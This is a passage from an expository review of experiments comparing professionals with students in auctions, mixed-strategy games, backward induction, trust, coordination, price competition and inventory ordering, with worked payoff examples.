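Card dealers did worse in an unfamiliar role. At card shows, they usually know more than the people they trade with. Harrison and List reversed this by telling one bidder the exact value and giving some dealers only an estimate. The share of dealers' bids that showed the winner's curse rose by about 24 percentage points, although the average amount they overbid did not clearly increase. Harrison and List conclude that dealers use a rule of thumb that works for unfamiliar goods but works less well in an unfamiliar role.

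The dealers lowered their bids more than other people did when the estimates became less precise. This suggests some understanding of the problem, and counts against the simpler explanation that they make low offers out of habit because they earn their living by buying cheaply. The contrast with the construction executives is still puzzling, because they too played a familiar role in an equally abstract auction. The dealers had at least ten practice auctions before the one that counted, but practice may not explain the difference, since the executives lost money over 24 paid rounds.

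### Footballers and random choices

A penalty taker who always kicks to the left is easier to stop. The kicker and the goalkeeper both do best to choose at random, in proportions the opponent can't exploit. Economists call this a mixed strategy, and in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, the equilibrium strategy is also called minimax. *Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) studied penalty kicks in professional matches and found that players succeeded equally often with each of their choices and did not follow a predictable sequence.

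In *Experientia docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) then brought professional footballers into a laboratory to play two games. One had the same structure as a penalty kick, and the other was a card game designed by the game theorist Barry O'Neill. Each player in the card game holds a joker and three other cards, and both show one card at the same time. The first player wins if both show the joker, or if they show two different cards and neither is the joker. Otherwise the second player wins.

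If the second player shows the joker with probability *q* and the other cards equally often, the first player wins with probability *q* by showing the joker and 2(1 − *q*)/3 by showing any other card. These are equal when *q* is 0.4, and at any other value the first player could win more often by choosing whichever option has the higher probability. The same calculation for the first player also gives 40%, so both should show the joker 40% of the time and each other card 20%. The professionals showed the joker 39.8% of the time and the other cards 20.0%, 19.8% and 20.4%. Their choices also looked independent from one round to the next, while students' did not. Palacios-Huerta and Volij concluded that the footballers had transferred a skill from the pitch to the laboratory.

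The proportions were suspiciously accurate. Over the 200 rounds in this experiment, a player choosing at random would show the joker 80 times on average, but would miss that number by more than 7 about a third of the time. Wooders (2010), in *Does Experience Teach?*, reanalysed the data and found that too many of the professionals were too close to the expected numbers. He also found that players who used a card too often in the first half of the session tended to use it too seldom in the second, as one would expect if they were trying to balance their totals rather than choosing at random.

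Okano (2014), in *Reexamination of Teams Play in Mixed-Strategy Game Experiment*, applied Wooders's tests to students who had played the same card game alone or in pairs that discussed each choice. At the 5% threshold, only 3 of 36 pairs departed from the equilibrium proportions, compared with 8 of 36 students playing alone; about two of 36 would do so by chance. The pairs also did not tend to reverse their pattern of play halfway through, as the footballers had. Pairs of students with no experience of taking penalties can therefore pass tests that professional footballers failed.

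In *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, Levitt, List and Reiley (2009) tried to reproduce the original result by running O'Neill's game with 24 students, 52 poker players at the World Series of Poker and 32 people from three American professional football teams. Depending on the group and role, roughly 20% to 45% of individuals departed significantly from the equilibrium proportions, compared with 5% of the footballers in the original study. The American footballers' overall proportions were further from equilibrium than those of the students or the poker players.

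The gap between the American and Spanish footballers is partly due to the Americans' shorter sessions. When the Americans played as the first player, 63% of them used at least one card more than 10 percentage points above or below its equilibrium frequency, and in the second role 25% did. Only 5% of the Spanish professionals missed by that much. The Americans played 75 rounds in each role, while the Spaniards played 200 in one. Someone who randomised perfectly would still miss by more than 10 points on at least one card about one time in seven over 75 rounds, but almost never over 200. So the 63% is strong evidence against equilibrium play, and the 25% is much weaker evidence.

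Levitt and colleagues also considered whether the professionals had deliberately departed from equilibrium to exploit weak opponents. They had some poker players compete against a computer that punished any predictable pattern, but the players still did not follow the theory. Other poker players played a simpler game against a computer that chose red and black cards equally often. The best response would have won 75% of the rounds on average, but the players won only 51%. They were poor at exploiting an opponent's mistakes in this game, as well as at hiding their own choices.

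When the researchers asked 12 of the footballers whether O'Neill's game reminded them of any other game, none mentioned penalty kicks. They asked the other 20 directly about penalties. Five called the two comparable, nine called them somewhat comparable, four saw no comparison, and two had thought of penalties only when asked. Many may have had little relevant skill to transfer, since few professionals ever take a penalty in a match. When asked about their penalty strategy, 44% described a fixed choice, such as always kicking left.

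The two experiments differed in other ways too. The Americans played teammates in their locker rooms, with no screens to hide the cards, while the Spaniards played people from other teams in a university laboratory. Levitt and colleagues do not know which difference mattered. Fréchette suggests that football may be an easier test than the laboratory. No player takes 200 penalties in a row against the same goalkeeper, so matches might never reveal a weakness that a long laboratory session exposes.

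### Chess players and the centipede game

Expert chess players choose moves by picturing a later position and reasoning back from it. Economists call this backward induction and often study it with the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass. The table shows the dollar payoffs used in *Checkmate* (Levitt, List and Sadoff, 2009).

| Turn | Who decides | First player's payoff if the game stops | Second player's payoff if the game stops |
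|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First player | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | Second player | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | First player | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | Second player | 8 | 32 |
| 5 | First player | 64 | 16 |
| 6 | Second player | 32 | 128 |
| Nobody stops | | 256 | 64 |

On the last turn, the second player should stop, because stopping earns $128 and passing earns $64. The first player, expecting this, should stop one turn earlier and take $64 instead of $32. The same argument applies at every earlier turn, so the first player should stop at once and take $4, but students almost never do.

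Palacios-Huerta and Volij reported in *Field centipedes* (2009) that chess players do. When highly ranked players met other chess players at tournaments, 69% of those who moved first stopped immediately. All 26 Grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess, did so. In a laboratory experiment that Fréchette describes, students who moved first were also more likely to stop immediately against a chess player than against another student. They may have expected a chess player to stop at the next turn.

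Levitt and colleagues closely followed the tournament design with 206 players at two American tournaments and found almost the opposite. Only 3.9% of first movers stopped immediately, and none of the 16 Grandmasters among them did. First movers who passed earned $44.85 on average, but would have got $4 by stopping. If opponents are likely to pass, passing is the better choice, so failing to stop is weak evidence about a player's ability to reason backwards.

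The American players may have brought a different habit from chess. Levitt and colleagues heard that tournament players sometimes agree in advance to a draw, or to split the prize money 60–40 between winner and loser. One Grandmaster said he passed because his opponent was a friend he could trust. Players used to such arrangements may see the centipede game as a chance to cooperate. This does not explain why Grandmasters at the other tournaments behaved so differently, and Fréchette sees no easy way to reconcile the two studies except through details of how the researchers ran them.

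Levitt and colleagues also had the chess players play a game called Race to 100, in which trust is irrelevant. Two players take turns adding a number to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. If they may add any number from 1 to 9, a player who brings the total to 90 is sure to win, because that player can reach 100 on the next turn whatever the opponent adds. The same is true of 80, 70 and so on down to 10. If they may add 1 to 10, the winning totals are 89, 78, 67 and so on down to 1.

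In the first version, 57% of pairs included a player who reached the first winning total and made no mistakes after that, compared with 13% in the second. The two versions require the same reasoning, but the winning totals in the first are multiples of ten, which are easier to spot. This small change in the numbers made a large difference even for people who practise backward induction every day. Playing the easier version first roughly doubled the share of pairs who had solved the harder one by the second winning total, 12, to nearly 30%. Fifteen players made no mistakes in either version. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and none stopped immediately.

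Later experiments with number guessing also suggest that skill is specific to a task. Fréchette describes two, by Bühren and Frank and by de Sousa and co-authors, in which chess players guessed about as far from the equilibrium as students, or further. De Sousa and co-authors included a two-player version. The lower of two guesses is always closer to two thirds of their average, so a guess of 0 cannot lose, and distrust of the opponent's reasoning cannot explain a high guess. Strong chess players still behaved much as students do, even when they knew that their opponents were strong too.

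### Traders and bankers

Financial markets give professionals frequent practice at judging other people's information. Fréchette describes an experiment on information cascades by Alevy, Haigh and List (2007) with professionals from the trading floor of the Chicago Board of Trade. In an information cascade, people ignore their own information and follow those who chose before them.

Suppose an asset is equally likely to be good or bad, and each trader gets a private hint that is right two thirds of the time. The first two traders follow their hints and say "good". A third trader with a "bad" hint now has two hints in favour and one against, so the chance that the asset is good is still two thirds. The third trader should say "good" too, and so should everyone after that, whatever their hints. If the first two hints were wrong, the whole group will be wrong.

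Professionals and students fell into cascades at similar rates and earned similar amounts. Most choices in both groups followed the rules of probability, though the professionals' did so slightly less often. The professionals' one advantage was that their choices did not depend on whether the payoffs were gains or losses, while the students' did. Their work may have taught them to treat the two alike, or people who do so may be more likely to become traders.

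Abbink and Rockenbach (2006) compared students with bank employees who worked in departments such as foreign exchange, bonds and futures. The participants had to price options, which give their owner the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. The theory of option pricing has a surprising implication that makes this a good test of professional knowledge. Suppose a share costs 100 and will be worth either 120 or 90 tomorrow, and anyone can borrow money overnight without interest. An option to buy the share tomorrow for 105 will be worth 15 or nothing. A trader can get exactly the same result by borrowing 45 and buying half a share for 50:

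- If the share rises to 120, the half share is worth 60, which leaves 15 after repaying the loan.
- If the share falls to 90, the half share is worth 45, which leaves nothing.

The half share costs the trader 5, so the option should also cost 5, whatever the chance of a rise. If someone offered 12 for the option, the trader could sell it, spend 5 on the half share and keep 7 without risk. Taking such a profit is called arbitrage.

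Fréchette reports that the bankers paid less attention than the students to the irrelevant chance of a rise. But the students' prices were closer to the theory on average and moved closer with practice, while the bankers' moved further away. The bankers also used arbitrage less. They may have been following pricing habits that work in a bank, where assets have more than two possible values and trading costs money. A researcher who used only students would have overestimated the theory's accuracy for these professionals and missed their better judgement about probability.

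### Narrow skills and missing cues

One explanation for these results is that expertise is narrow. Contractors know how to price particular kinds of building, and chess players know chess positions. Neither kind of knowledge is about auctions or backward induction in general, so it does not help in another game with the same structure. Dyer and colleagues favour this explanation for the construction executives, who they believe had learned rules of thumb for specific situations and could not apply them in the laboratory.

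Another explanation is that professionals have a more general skill but need a cue to use it. Neutral instructions remove the words, objects and routines by which they normally recognise the kind of problem they are facing. On this view, the footballers might have randomised well if the experimenter had told them they were taking penalties. The best evidence is that the Chinese managers played the ratchet game more strategically when the instructions described a business.

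Van Essen and Wooders (2013), in *Blind Stealing*, kept the language of poker to try to make it as easy as possible for players to apply their experience. They recruited 34 students with experience of online poker and 42 without, and had each play a simplified two-person game against someone from the same group. The deck had one ace and three kings. One player could bet or fold, and the other could then call the bet or fold. In equilibrium, the first player bluffs with a king half the time, and the second calls with a king three quarters of the time. Both groups bet too often, but the experienced players were closer to the equilibrium. They also called at about the right rate, while the novices called too often. By the second half of the session, the novices had improved so much that the two groups no longer differed reliably.

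This fits the idea that cues help, but also the idea that skill is narrow, because the game was very close to real poker. Van Essen and Wooders did not run a version with neutral words, so they could not tell whether the language made the difference. They found that players who bet aggressively online also did so in the laboratory, so familiar language may bring out a person's style as well as their skill.

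Narrow expertise explains more of the evidence. The chess players' success in Race to 100 depended on which numbers won, although both versions used the same neutral language. Burns's auction gave the wool buyers plenty of cues because it resembled their own market, and those cues probably encouraged the habit that cost them money. The sports-card dealers avoided the winner's curse in an abstract auction with no cues from their trade. Still, the results from China suggest that some managers play below their ability when the instructions are neutral. Cues may matter most when a manager has already faced the same problem at work.

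An experiment with construction executives could distinguish between these explanations and test whether industry practices are the main protection. The experimenter would randomly assign executives and students to one of four versions of the auction. The table shows the players' earnings that each explanation predicts.

| Version | If skill is narrow | If cues are missing | If industry practices protect contractors |
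|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | Both groups lose | Both groups lose | Both groups lose |
| Construction words, same payoffs | Both groups lose | Executives do better than students | Both groups lose |
| Construction words, with plans and cost records to estimate from | Executives do better than students | Executives do better than students | Both groups lose |
| Construction words, with change orders | Both groups do better | Both groups do better, executives most | Both groups do better |

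The second version matters most because it changes only the words. It needs students as well as executives because a business description can help anyone, as it did in the market-entry game. To show an effect of habits carried from work, the executives would have to improve more than the students. For the version with plans and records, the experimenter could follow *Do current and future managers think alike?* (Otamendi and Doncel, 2016), in which energy-company managers and economics students bid in a copy of a real auction for capacity to unload liquefied natural gas.

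Each person should bid against computer rivals that all follow the same strategy. Executives would then not lose money just because others in the room bid recklessly, and each would provide an independent observation. The experiment would still need hundreds of executives. A cheaper first step would be to bring back footballers who regularly take penalties, tell a random half of them that O'Neill's game is like a penalty kick, and see whether the hint makes their choices harder to predict.

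## Bargaining, cooperation and price competition

A bidder in an auction only has to work out what the other bidders will do. Managers also have to reach deals that both sides accept, persuade staff to work together and decide how far to trust a partner. In games that involve these tasks, players may behave differently because they want different things, as well as because some reason better. A player who cares about fairness may reject a profitable offer that seems unfair, and a persuasive player may earn more than one who is good at calculating.

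### Salespeople from General Electric

The earliest comparison of businesspeople and students in experimental economics that Fréchette knows of was a bargaining study. Siegel and Harnett (1964), in *Bargaining Behavior*, compared college students with "mature industrial personnel". Fréchette, who credits the study to Lawrence Fouraker and co-authors, says these were sales staff at General Electric.

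Two years earlier, Fouraker, Siegel and Harnett had published *An Experimental Disposition of Alternative Bilateral Monopoly Models* (1962), on markets with one buyer and one seller, in which one side had an advantage over the other. An invented example shows why it can matter whether people in such a market know each other's profit. A seller with no costs names a price *P*, and the buyer chooses a quantity *Q*. The buyer's profit is

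(12 − P)Q − Q²/2

so a buyer who wants to earn as much as possible buys 12 − *P* units.

| Price | Units bought | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 18 |
| 5 | 7 | 35 | 24.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 | 32 |

If both care only about their own money, the seller charges 6 and earns twice as much as the buyer. A buyer who can see both profits may resent this and buy five units instead of six, which costs the buyer only 0.5 but the seller 6. A seller who expects that reaction, or who dislikes unequal deals, may charge 4. A buyer who cannot see the seller's profit cannot tell that the deal is unequal.

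Fréchette reports that in the General Electric study, both sales staff and students reached results further from the equilibrium and closer to an equal split when the bargainers knew each other's profits. Siegel and Harnett found the two groups notably similar in their bids and in the agreements they reached.

The study is weaker evidence than this agreement suggests. Its main purpose was to test a theory, and *Bargaining Behavior* describes the comparison of the two groups as informal and suggestive. The researchers also paid the groups at different rates. Fréchette found no mention of how those rates compared with the value of each group's time, so weak incentives could have hidden a difference in bargaining skill.

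### Leading a team out of a bad equilibrium

In some games, everyone wants the same result but nobody can reach it alone. Brandts (2009), in *Overcoming Coordination Failure in Firms and Organizations*, gives the example of an assembly line that moves only as fast as its slowest worker. Economists call a game with this structure a weakest-link game. In Brandts's version, four employees each choose how many hours a week to work hard: 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. An employee who chooses effort *E* earns

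200 − 5E + B × (lowest effort in the team)

where *B* is a bonus rate. The table gives an employee's earnings in laboratory money when the bonus rate is 6.

| Lowest effort among the other three | Employee chooses 0 | Chooses 10 | Chooses 20 | Chooses 30 | Chooses 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 150 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 10 | 200 | 210 | 160 | 110 | 60 |
| 20 | 200 | 210 | 220 | 170 | 120 |
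| 30 | 200 | 210 | 220 | 230 | 180 |
| 40 | 200 | 210 | 220 | 230 | 240 |

Each employee earns 240 if all four choose 40 and 200 if all four choose 0, and both outcomes are equilibria. An employee in a team stuck at 0 who tries 10 loses 50 if anyone stays at 0 and gains only 10 if everyone follows. Trying 10 is worthwhile only if the chance that all three others follow is at least 5/*B*, where *B* is the bonus rate, or five in six here. If the three decide independently, each must be 94% likely to follow. Raising the bonus rate to 14 lowers this individual probability to 71% (Brandts gives 76%, which does not match his payoffs).

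The manager's profit is 100 + (60 − 4*B*) times the team's lowest effort, where *B* is the bonus rate. With a bonus rate of 6, raising the lowest effort from 0 to 40 increases profit from 100 to 1,540. With a rate of 14, the same improvement increases it only to 260. Managers who can persuade the team to raise effort together therefore earn far more than those who have to pay higher bonuses to get the same change.

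Brandts and David Cooper ran this game with undergraduates in Cleveland and Barcelona. For ten rounds the bonus rate was 6 and the managers could only watch. By the tenth round, the lowest effort was zero in 77 of 86 teams. For the next 20 rounds, the managers set the bonus and, in some versions, typed messages to the employees. Teams recovered better when more communication was possible.

Over their first five rounds, the student managers who went on to earn more than the median offered almost the same average bonus rate as the others (8.92 against 8.72) but sent about twice as many relevant messages. They more often asked for effort, explained what everyone stood to gain and drew attention to the bonus. Brandts and Cooper (2005) estimate that when the lowest effort in the previous round had been zero, raising the bonus rate by one point added about 8 to a manager's profit, while asking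 for effort added 39. They conclude, as their title puts it, *It's What You Say Not What You Pay*. But the managers chose their own messages, so some messages may have been a response to higher effort rather than a cause of it. One manager, for instance, thanked the employees and announced a higher bonus after they had already raised their effort.

Cooper (2006), in *Are experienced managers experts at overcoming coordination failure?*, compared executive MBA students with undergraduates in the role of manager. He treats the executive MBA students as experienced managers, and the label fits them better than it fits many people in such programmes. All had worked for at least ten years, including at least five in a supervisory role, and they earned more than $120,000 a year on average.

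Teams managed by executives recovered from coordination failure significantly faster than teams managed by undergraduates, but by the end the lowest effort, bonuses and profits were similar in both groups. Cooper attributes the executives' early lead to their more frequent use of messages that had worked for undergraduates. They did not offer better bonuses or communicate in a fundamentally different way.

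Cooper's experiment is unusually good evidence of a difference in skill, because all the employees were undergraduates. The executives therefore did not have the advantage of playing with other executives. In the Chinese ratchet game, managers may have played more strategically because they faced other managers. The executives' lead in Cooper's experiment could still reflect the kind of people who become supervisors rather than what they learned on the job.

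### Short and long experiments

How well students stand in for managers in a game like Cooper's depends partly on how many rounds the experiment runs. Suppose executives raise their teams' lowest effort to 10 hours in the first round, 20 in the second and 30 from the third onwards, while students reach 10 in the first round, 20 in the fourth and 30 in the seventh. Over three rounds, the average would be 20 hours for executives and 10 for students. Over 20 rounds, the averages would be 28.5 and 25.5, with no gap in the last round.

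Researchers can therefore use students to study where a team eventually settles, if they let them play for a long time, but should recruit managers to study how quickly a new manager will turn a team around. The early rounds may also be the most realistic, since managers seldom get 20 attempts at the same problem with the same staff and a fresh payoff each time.

Treatment effects can also depend on timing. Telling participants in the manager role which messages work would probably help undergraduates in the early rounds, but it would help executives less because they already send those messages. An experimenter who tested such advice on students for only a few rounds could overestimate the value of leadership training for experienced supervisors.

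Playing more rounds does not always make students and other groups behave more alike. In the Oxford public good game, the gap between students and other residents was no longer clearly different from zero by the tenth round. But Fréchette also describes Cadsby and Maynes's experiment comparing students with nurses, in which players received a public good only if their contributions reached a threshold. The students began close to the threshold and fell well below it, while the nurses began far above it and ended close to it. An experimenter who stopped early would have missed the students' failure to provide the good.

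### Trust among chief executives

Fehr and List (2004), in *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives*, ran the Costa Rican trust experiment mentioned earlier. Their participants were 76 chief executives of coffee mills, most of them recruited at an industry conference, and 126 students from the University of Costa Rica. Each player started with ten units of money. The sender could pass any number to the receiver, and the researchers tripled the amount. The sender also said how much they wanted back, and the receiver decided how much to return.

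Everyone played two versions, each with a different anonymous partner. In one, the sender could only request an amount back. In the other, the sender could also threaten a fine of four units, which the sender would not receive, if the receiver returned less than requested. If players are selfish, senders should always use the threat. For example, a sender who passes on one unit, requests three and threatens the fine ends up with 12, because a selfish receiver would rather return three units than lose four.

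| | Students | Chief executives |
|---|---|---|
| Units sent, no threat possible | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| Units sent, threat possible | 5.0 | 7.3 |
| Share returned, no threat possible | 32% | 44% |
| Share returned, threat possible but not used | 53% | 61% |
| Share returned, threat used | 35% | 33% |
| Senders who used the threat | 79% | 61% |

The executives sent more than the students in both versions, and they returned a larger share except under a threat. Students would therefore have been poor stand-ins for estimating levels of trust, but better ones for estimating how receivers react to a larger transfer. In Fehr and List's preferred analysis, each extra unit sent brought back 0.94 more units from students and 0.93 from executives, although a simpler analysis gave 0.79 and 1.2.

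Among both students and executives, receivers returned much more when the sender could have threatened them but chose not to. Fehr and List suggest that receivers saw this restraint as a sign of trust and repaid it. Senders who chose not to threaten had also sent more money, which could explain part of the result, but the difference remained after adjusting for the amount sent. Only 13 students and 15 executives made this choice, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

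The groups agree less on whether making a threat is worse than having no threat available. Executives returned 33% under a threat and 44% when no threat was available, but students returned slightly more under a threat. After adjusting for the amount sent, the drop among executives is significant at the 10% level but not at 5%, and the effect among students is close to zero. A study with students alone would have suggested that threats are useless, while the executives' results weakly suggest that they do harm.

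The receivers' choices are better evidence about preferences than the senders'. A receiver does not have to predict what the sender will do and will not knowingly meet the sender again, so returning money only reduces the receiver's earnings. The executives' larger returns may reflect a sense of fairness, a habit formed in long business relationships or a wish to look good to the experimenter.

Senders have to forecast how much they will get back. Each unit sent brought back about 1.1 units on average among students and 1.3 among executives. Even a selfish sender therefore had more reason to send money to an executive, and the executives may have sent more because they correctly expected larger returns. Pairing executives with students, as Cooper did, would help separate generosity from accurate expectations. If executives sent less once they knew they were facing students, expectations would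 explain at least part of the gap.

The executives may have behaved differently from the students for reasons other than management experience. They were older and richer, and far more of them were men. Each unit was worth $2 to an executive and $0.20 to a student. The executives earned about $65 on average. The students averaged $5.65, nearly three times what they could earn in an hour at a good job. Fehr and List did not try to recruit people who resembled the executives but did not run companies, so they could not isolate the effect of running one.

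### A bonus inside a software company

In *Incentive and Signaling Effects of Bonus Payments*, Deversi and Spantig (2026) tested whether bonuses can also discourage cooperation, in an experiment with 47 managers and 401 employees of a large software company. Employees who see a manager pay for cooperation may infer that their colleagues would otherwise do little, and so do less themselves.

Three employees each had ten tokens, worth one euro apiece, and could put some into a common account. Each token in the account paid half a token to each employee and half a token to the manager. The manager could give up five tokens to create a bonus of three tokens for the employee who contributed most. Some managers first learned that 369 other employees had contributed an average of 7.9 tokens in an earlier game without a bonus. Their employees knew that the manager had received information about contributions,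 but not what it was.

A selfish manager who has this information should not pay for a bonus. Three employees who contribute 7.9 tokens each already put in 23.7 of their 30 tokens, so the bonus could bring in at most another 6.3. The manager would get half of that, less than the five tokens the bonus costs. An employee who assumed that managers care only about money should therefore have taken a bonus from an informed manager as a sign that other people contribute little.

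Among the employees, by contrast, bonuses raised expectations of colleagues' cooperation whether or not the manager was informed. When managers had no information, a bonus raised expected cooperation by 44% and actual cooperation by 24%. Employees thought managers who expected high cooperation were more likely to pay for a bonus, and apparently saw the bonus as a reward. In a follow-up survey experiment with employees elsewhere, a cooperative setting also made people more likely to interpret a bonus this way.

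Deversi and Spantig contrast their result with earlier laboratory studies in which participants did seem to infer bad news from an incentive, or good news from its absence. Besides using different participants, some of the earlier studies had people work on individual tasks or face penalties instead of bonuses. The company's employees were also used to cooperating with one another, whereas students in a laboratory may know nothing about their partners. Running the software company's game with students would show whether the subject pool matters, and adding a second group of students who had already worked together could show whether familiarity explains the difference.

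### Prices and agreements

Competition authorities forbid rivals to agree on prices, but firms can keep prices high without talking, as in the repeated pricing game. Laboratory experiments can measure how much an agreement adds to prices by letting some players communicate and not others. The results depend on how well players keep prices high without communicating.

| | Price without communication | Price with communication | Effect of communication |
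|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 2 | 8 | +6 |
| Managers | 6 | 8 | +2 |

A regulator with only the students' results would correctly conclude that preventing communication lowers prices, but would expect a cut of 6 when managers' prices fall by only 2. The regulator would also expect a price of 2 where firms obey the law, when managers would still charge 6. If students kept prices high without talking and managers did not, the regulator would instead underestimate the cut and expect too high a price.

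In *Subject pool effects in price competition games*, Beyer, Tebbe and colleagues (2019) compared students with professionals. Participants competed on price in two-firm markets, either with or without communication, and the two groups behaved significantly differently. The important question for competition policy is whether communication changed prices by the same amount in both groups, which a difference in overall prices cannot show.

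In a 1988 market experiment described by Fréchette, DeJong and co-authors found no significant differences in prices, quality or expected profits between students and members of a professional accounting council. Sellers offered a service at a certain quality and price, and buyers chose among the offers. A seller whose quality was too low had to cover any loss to the buyer. The incentives were unusual, and sellers chose quality as well as price, so the result is weak evidence on whether managers collude more than students.

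Firms may also compete by choosing how much to produce, after which the market sets the price. Economists call this Cournot competition. Suppose the price is 24 minus total output and production costs nothing. The table compares the equilibrium of a single round with the outcome when firms agree to maximise joint profit.

| | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Output per firm in equilibrium | 8 | 6 |
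| Price in equilibrium | 8 | 6 |
| Profit per firm in equilibrium | 64 | 36 |
| Output per firm under the agreement | 6 | 4 |
| Price under the agreement | 12 | 12 |
| Profit per firm under the agreement | 72 | 48 |
| Profit from breaking the agreement once | 81 | 64 |

With two firms, the agreement raises each firm's profit by an eighth, and a firm that breaks it gains another eighth for one round. With three firms, both gains are a third. In a market where identical firms compete on price, the gain from an agreement is much larger, because without one, undercutting can drive profits almost to zero. So students and managers may respond alike to communication in one kind of market but not in the other.

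*Subject pool effects in price competition games* cites several experiments by Waichman, Requate and Siang on Cournot competition. They studied managers and students in Germany and Malaysia, markets with two and three firms, and the role of communication. Using two countries is a useful safeguard, because students differ from one university to another.

### Telling preferences from skill in a pricing game

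If managers charge higher prices than students, they may be better at foreseeing retaliation, more reluctant to undercut a rival or more confident that the rival will not undercut them. An experimenter may be able to bring students up to the managers' level of skill by giving them more practice, as seems to have happened in Cooper's experiment, but practice is less likely to change students' preferences.

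Having participants play against a computer can separate skill at looking ahead from trust and concern for a rival. In the pricing game that Normann and colleagues used, the experimenter could announce that the computer will charge 4 in the first round and afterwards copy the player's previous price. A player who always charges 4 earns 120 talers a round. A player who cuts to 3 earns 180 in that round, but the computer then charges 3 in the next. If the player goes straight back to 4, they earn nothing in that next round, so they make 180 over the two rounds instead of 240. No human rival loses money, and the player does not have to trust anyone, so if managers still keep prices higher than students do, they are probably better at looking ahead.

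If managers undercut less often than students only when the rival is human, the experimenter can ask players to predict the rival's price and pay them for correct answers. Deversi and Spantig similarly paid employees five euros for correctly predicting their colleagues' average contribution. If managers expect a price of 4 and students expect 3, the two groups differ in their expectations. If their predictions match and managers still undercut less often, managers may dislike undercutting or expect a harsher response in the next round. Asking players to also predict what the rival would charge after being undercut would help distinguish these two explanations.

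## Running a simulated business

Besides setting prices and motivating staff, managers order stock, schedule production and choose which products to develop. Researchers have turned these tasks into games too. Because the games resemble real work, experienced managers ought to have a better chance of outplaying students in them than in an abstract auction.

Researchers who study these tasks sometimes call MBA students managers. In *Managerial Decision-Making in Non-Market Environments*, de Figueiredo and de Figueiredo (2002) surveyed nearly 300 MBA students on non-market strategy, which covers a company's dealings with lawmakers, regulators and courts. In their summary, they report that "managers" were very good at simple, single-stage problems but had much more trouble with complex ones. Whether working managers would do the same depends on how closely MBA students resemble them.

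### Production schedules and research projects

Later researchers usually cite Remus (1986), *Graduate students as surrogates for managers in experiments on business decision making*, for finding no significant difference between graduate students and managers in scheduling production.

*Using students as subjects in experiments on decision support systems* (Remus, 1989) reports a later experiment in which undergraduate business students and managers scheduled production with the help of software. The two groups differed significantly in their costs, how effective their decision rules were and how erratically they decided. These differences appeared while participants were still learning and persisted after their decisions had settled.

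A bad rule and erratic decisions can be equally expensive. Suppose the cost of a mistake is the square of its size. A planner who always makes 10 units too many loses 100 per period. A planner who alternates between 10 too many and 10 too few also loses 100, despite being right on average. The first planner would benefit from a better production target, while the second mainly needs to follow a rule consistently. An experimenter who measured only costs could mistake one problem for the other.

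In *Students as Surrogates for Managers in a Decision-making Environment*, Hughes and Gibson (1991) compared students with decision makers from industry before and after both groups learned to use software for building decision aids. They concluded that the students were not adequate surrogates.

Graduate students do not always match managers either. In *An Experimental Investigation of Decision Making in a Simulated Research and Development Environment* (1973), research managers and MBA students played a simple game about projects whose technical success was uncertain. The two groups played significantly differently. Players often departed from the choices decision theory recommends, although the managers accepted the theory as a standard of rational thought. The managers' departures therefore look more like mistakes than a considered preference for another standard.

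If Remus's two results are both right, graduate students resemble managers more than undergraduates do. But the results come from separate experiments, so something other than level of study could explain the contrast. A better test would put undergraduates, graduate students and managers through the same task.

### Ordering before demand is known

Bolton, Ockenfels and Thonemann (2012), in *Managers and Students as Newsvendors*, ran such a test with a standard inventory problem. A newsvendor must decide how many papers to buy before knowing how many people will want one. Unsold papers are worthless, and customers who find none left go elsewhere. Clothing companies face a similar problem when they order a season's stock in advance.

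Suppose each item costs 3 and sells for 12, and demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100. An extra item earns 9 if it sells and loses 3 if it doesn't, so it is worth ordering as long as it has at least a 25% chance of selling. In general, if the price is *p* and the cost is *c*, the best order is the quantity that will cover demand with probability

(p − c)/p

In the example this is 9/12, or 75%, so the newsvendor should order 75 items. If the cost were 9 instead of 3, the probability would be 25% and the best order would be 25.

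| Order | Average profit |
|---|---|
| 50 | 303.00 |
| 60 | 327.60 |
| 75 | 342.00 |
| 100 | 306.00 |

In experiments, people typically order too little when the best order is above average demand and too much when it is below. Researchers call this the pull-to-centre effect. A player in the example might order 60, which is too close to the average demand of 50.5.

Bolton and colleagues compared first-year business students, graduate business students and experienced procurement managers, who buy goods for their companies. For the first 40 rounds, the players knew the price, the cost and some past demand figures. They then learned that demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100 and played another 40 rounds. Finally, they had a lesson in calculating the best order and played 20 more. All three groups ordered too close to average demand and showed no learning within any phase,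 but they did better after the lesson.

The managers used the information and the lesson no better than the students did. Managers with more education or a higher position did better than other managers. In an earlier version of the paper, Bolton, Ockenfels and Thonemann (2008) described larger differences between the groups. Work experience seemed most valuable when players knew only past demand. Once players had enough information to calculate the best order, the students caught up with the managers, and students who had taken a course in operations management overtook them. In *Who Is the Best at Making Decisions?*, Bolton, Ockenfels and Thonemann (2010) told practitioners that managers repeat novices' mistakes and often learn more slowly.

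Students are therefore good stand-ins for managers in studies of whether people order too close to the average, but they may be worse in studies of how much training helps. If the 2008 account is right, a company that tested a course on business students would overestimate how much the course would help its own buyers. The managers may also have had less reason to concentrate, because all three groups played for the same incentives.

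The results of individual orders are misleading, which helps explain why people who order goods for a living don't learn to do it better. In the example, a newsvendor who orders 75 would have earned more by ordering 60 whenever demand is 63 or less, which happens in 63% of rounds. Ordering 75 is better on average only because it earns much more in the remaining 37%.

Suppose a player wants enough results for the average profit advantage of ordering 75 over ordering 60 to be twice its standard error, a common rule of thumb for ruling out chance. If the player works out what both orders would have earned in every round, this takes about 120 rounds. If the player instead orders 60 for a while, then 75, and compares the profits, it takes about 2,800 rounds of each. A fashion buyer who orders twice a year sees only 80 results in a 40-year career.

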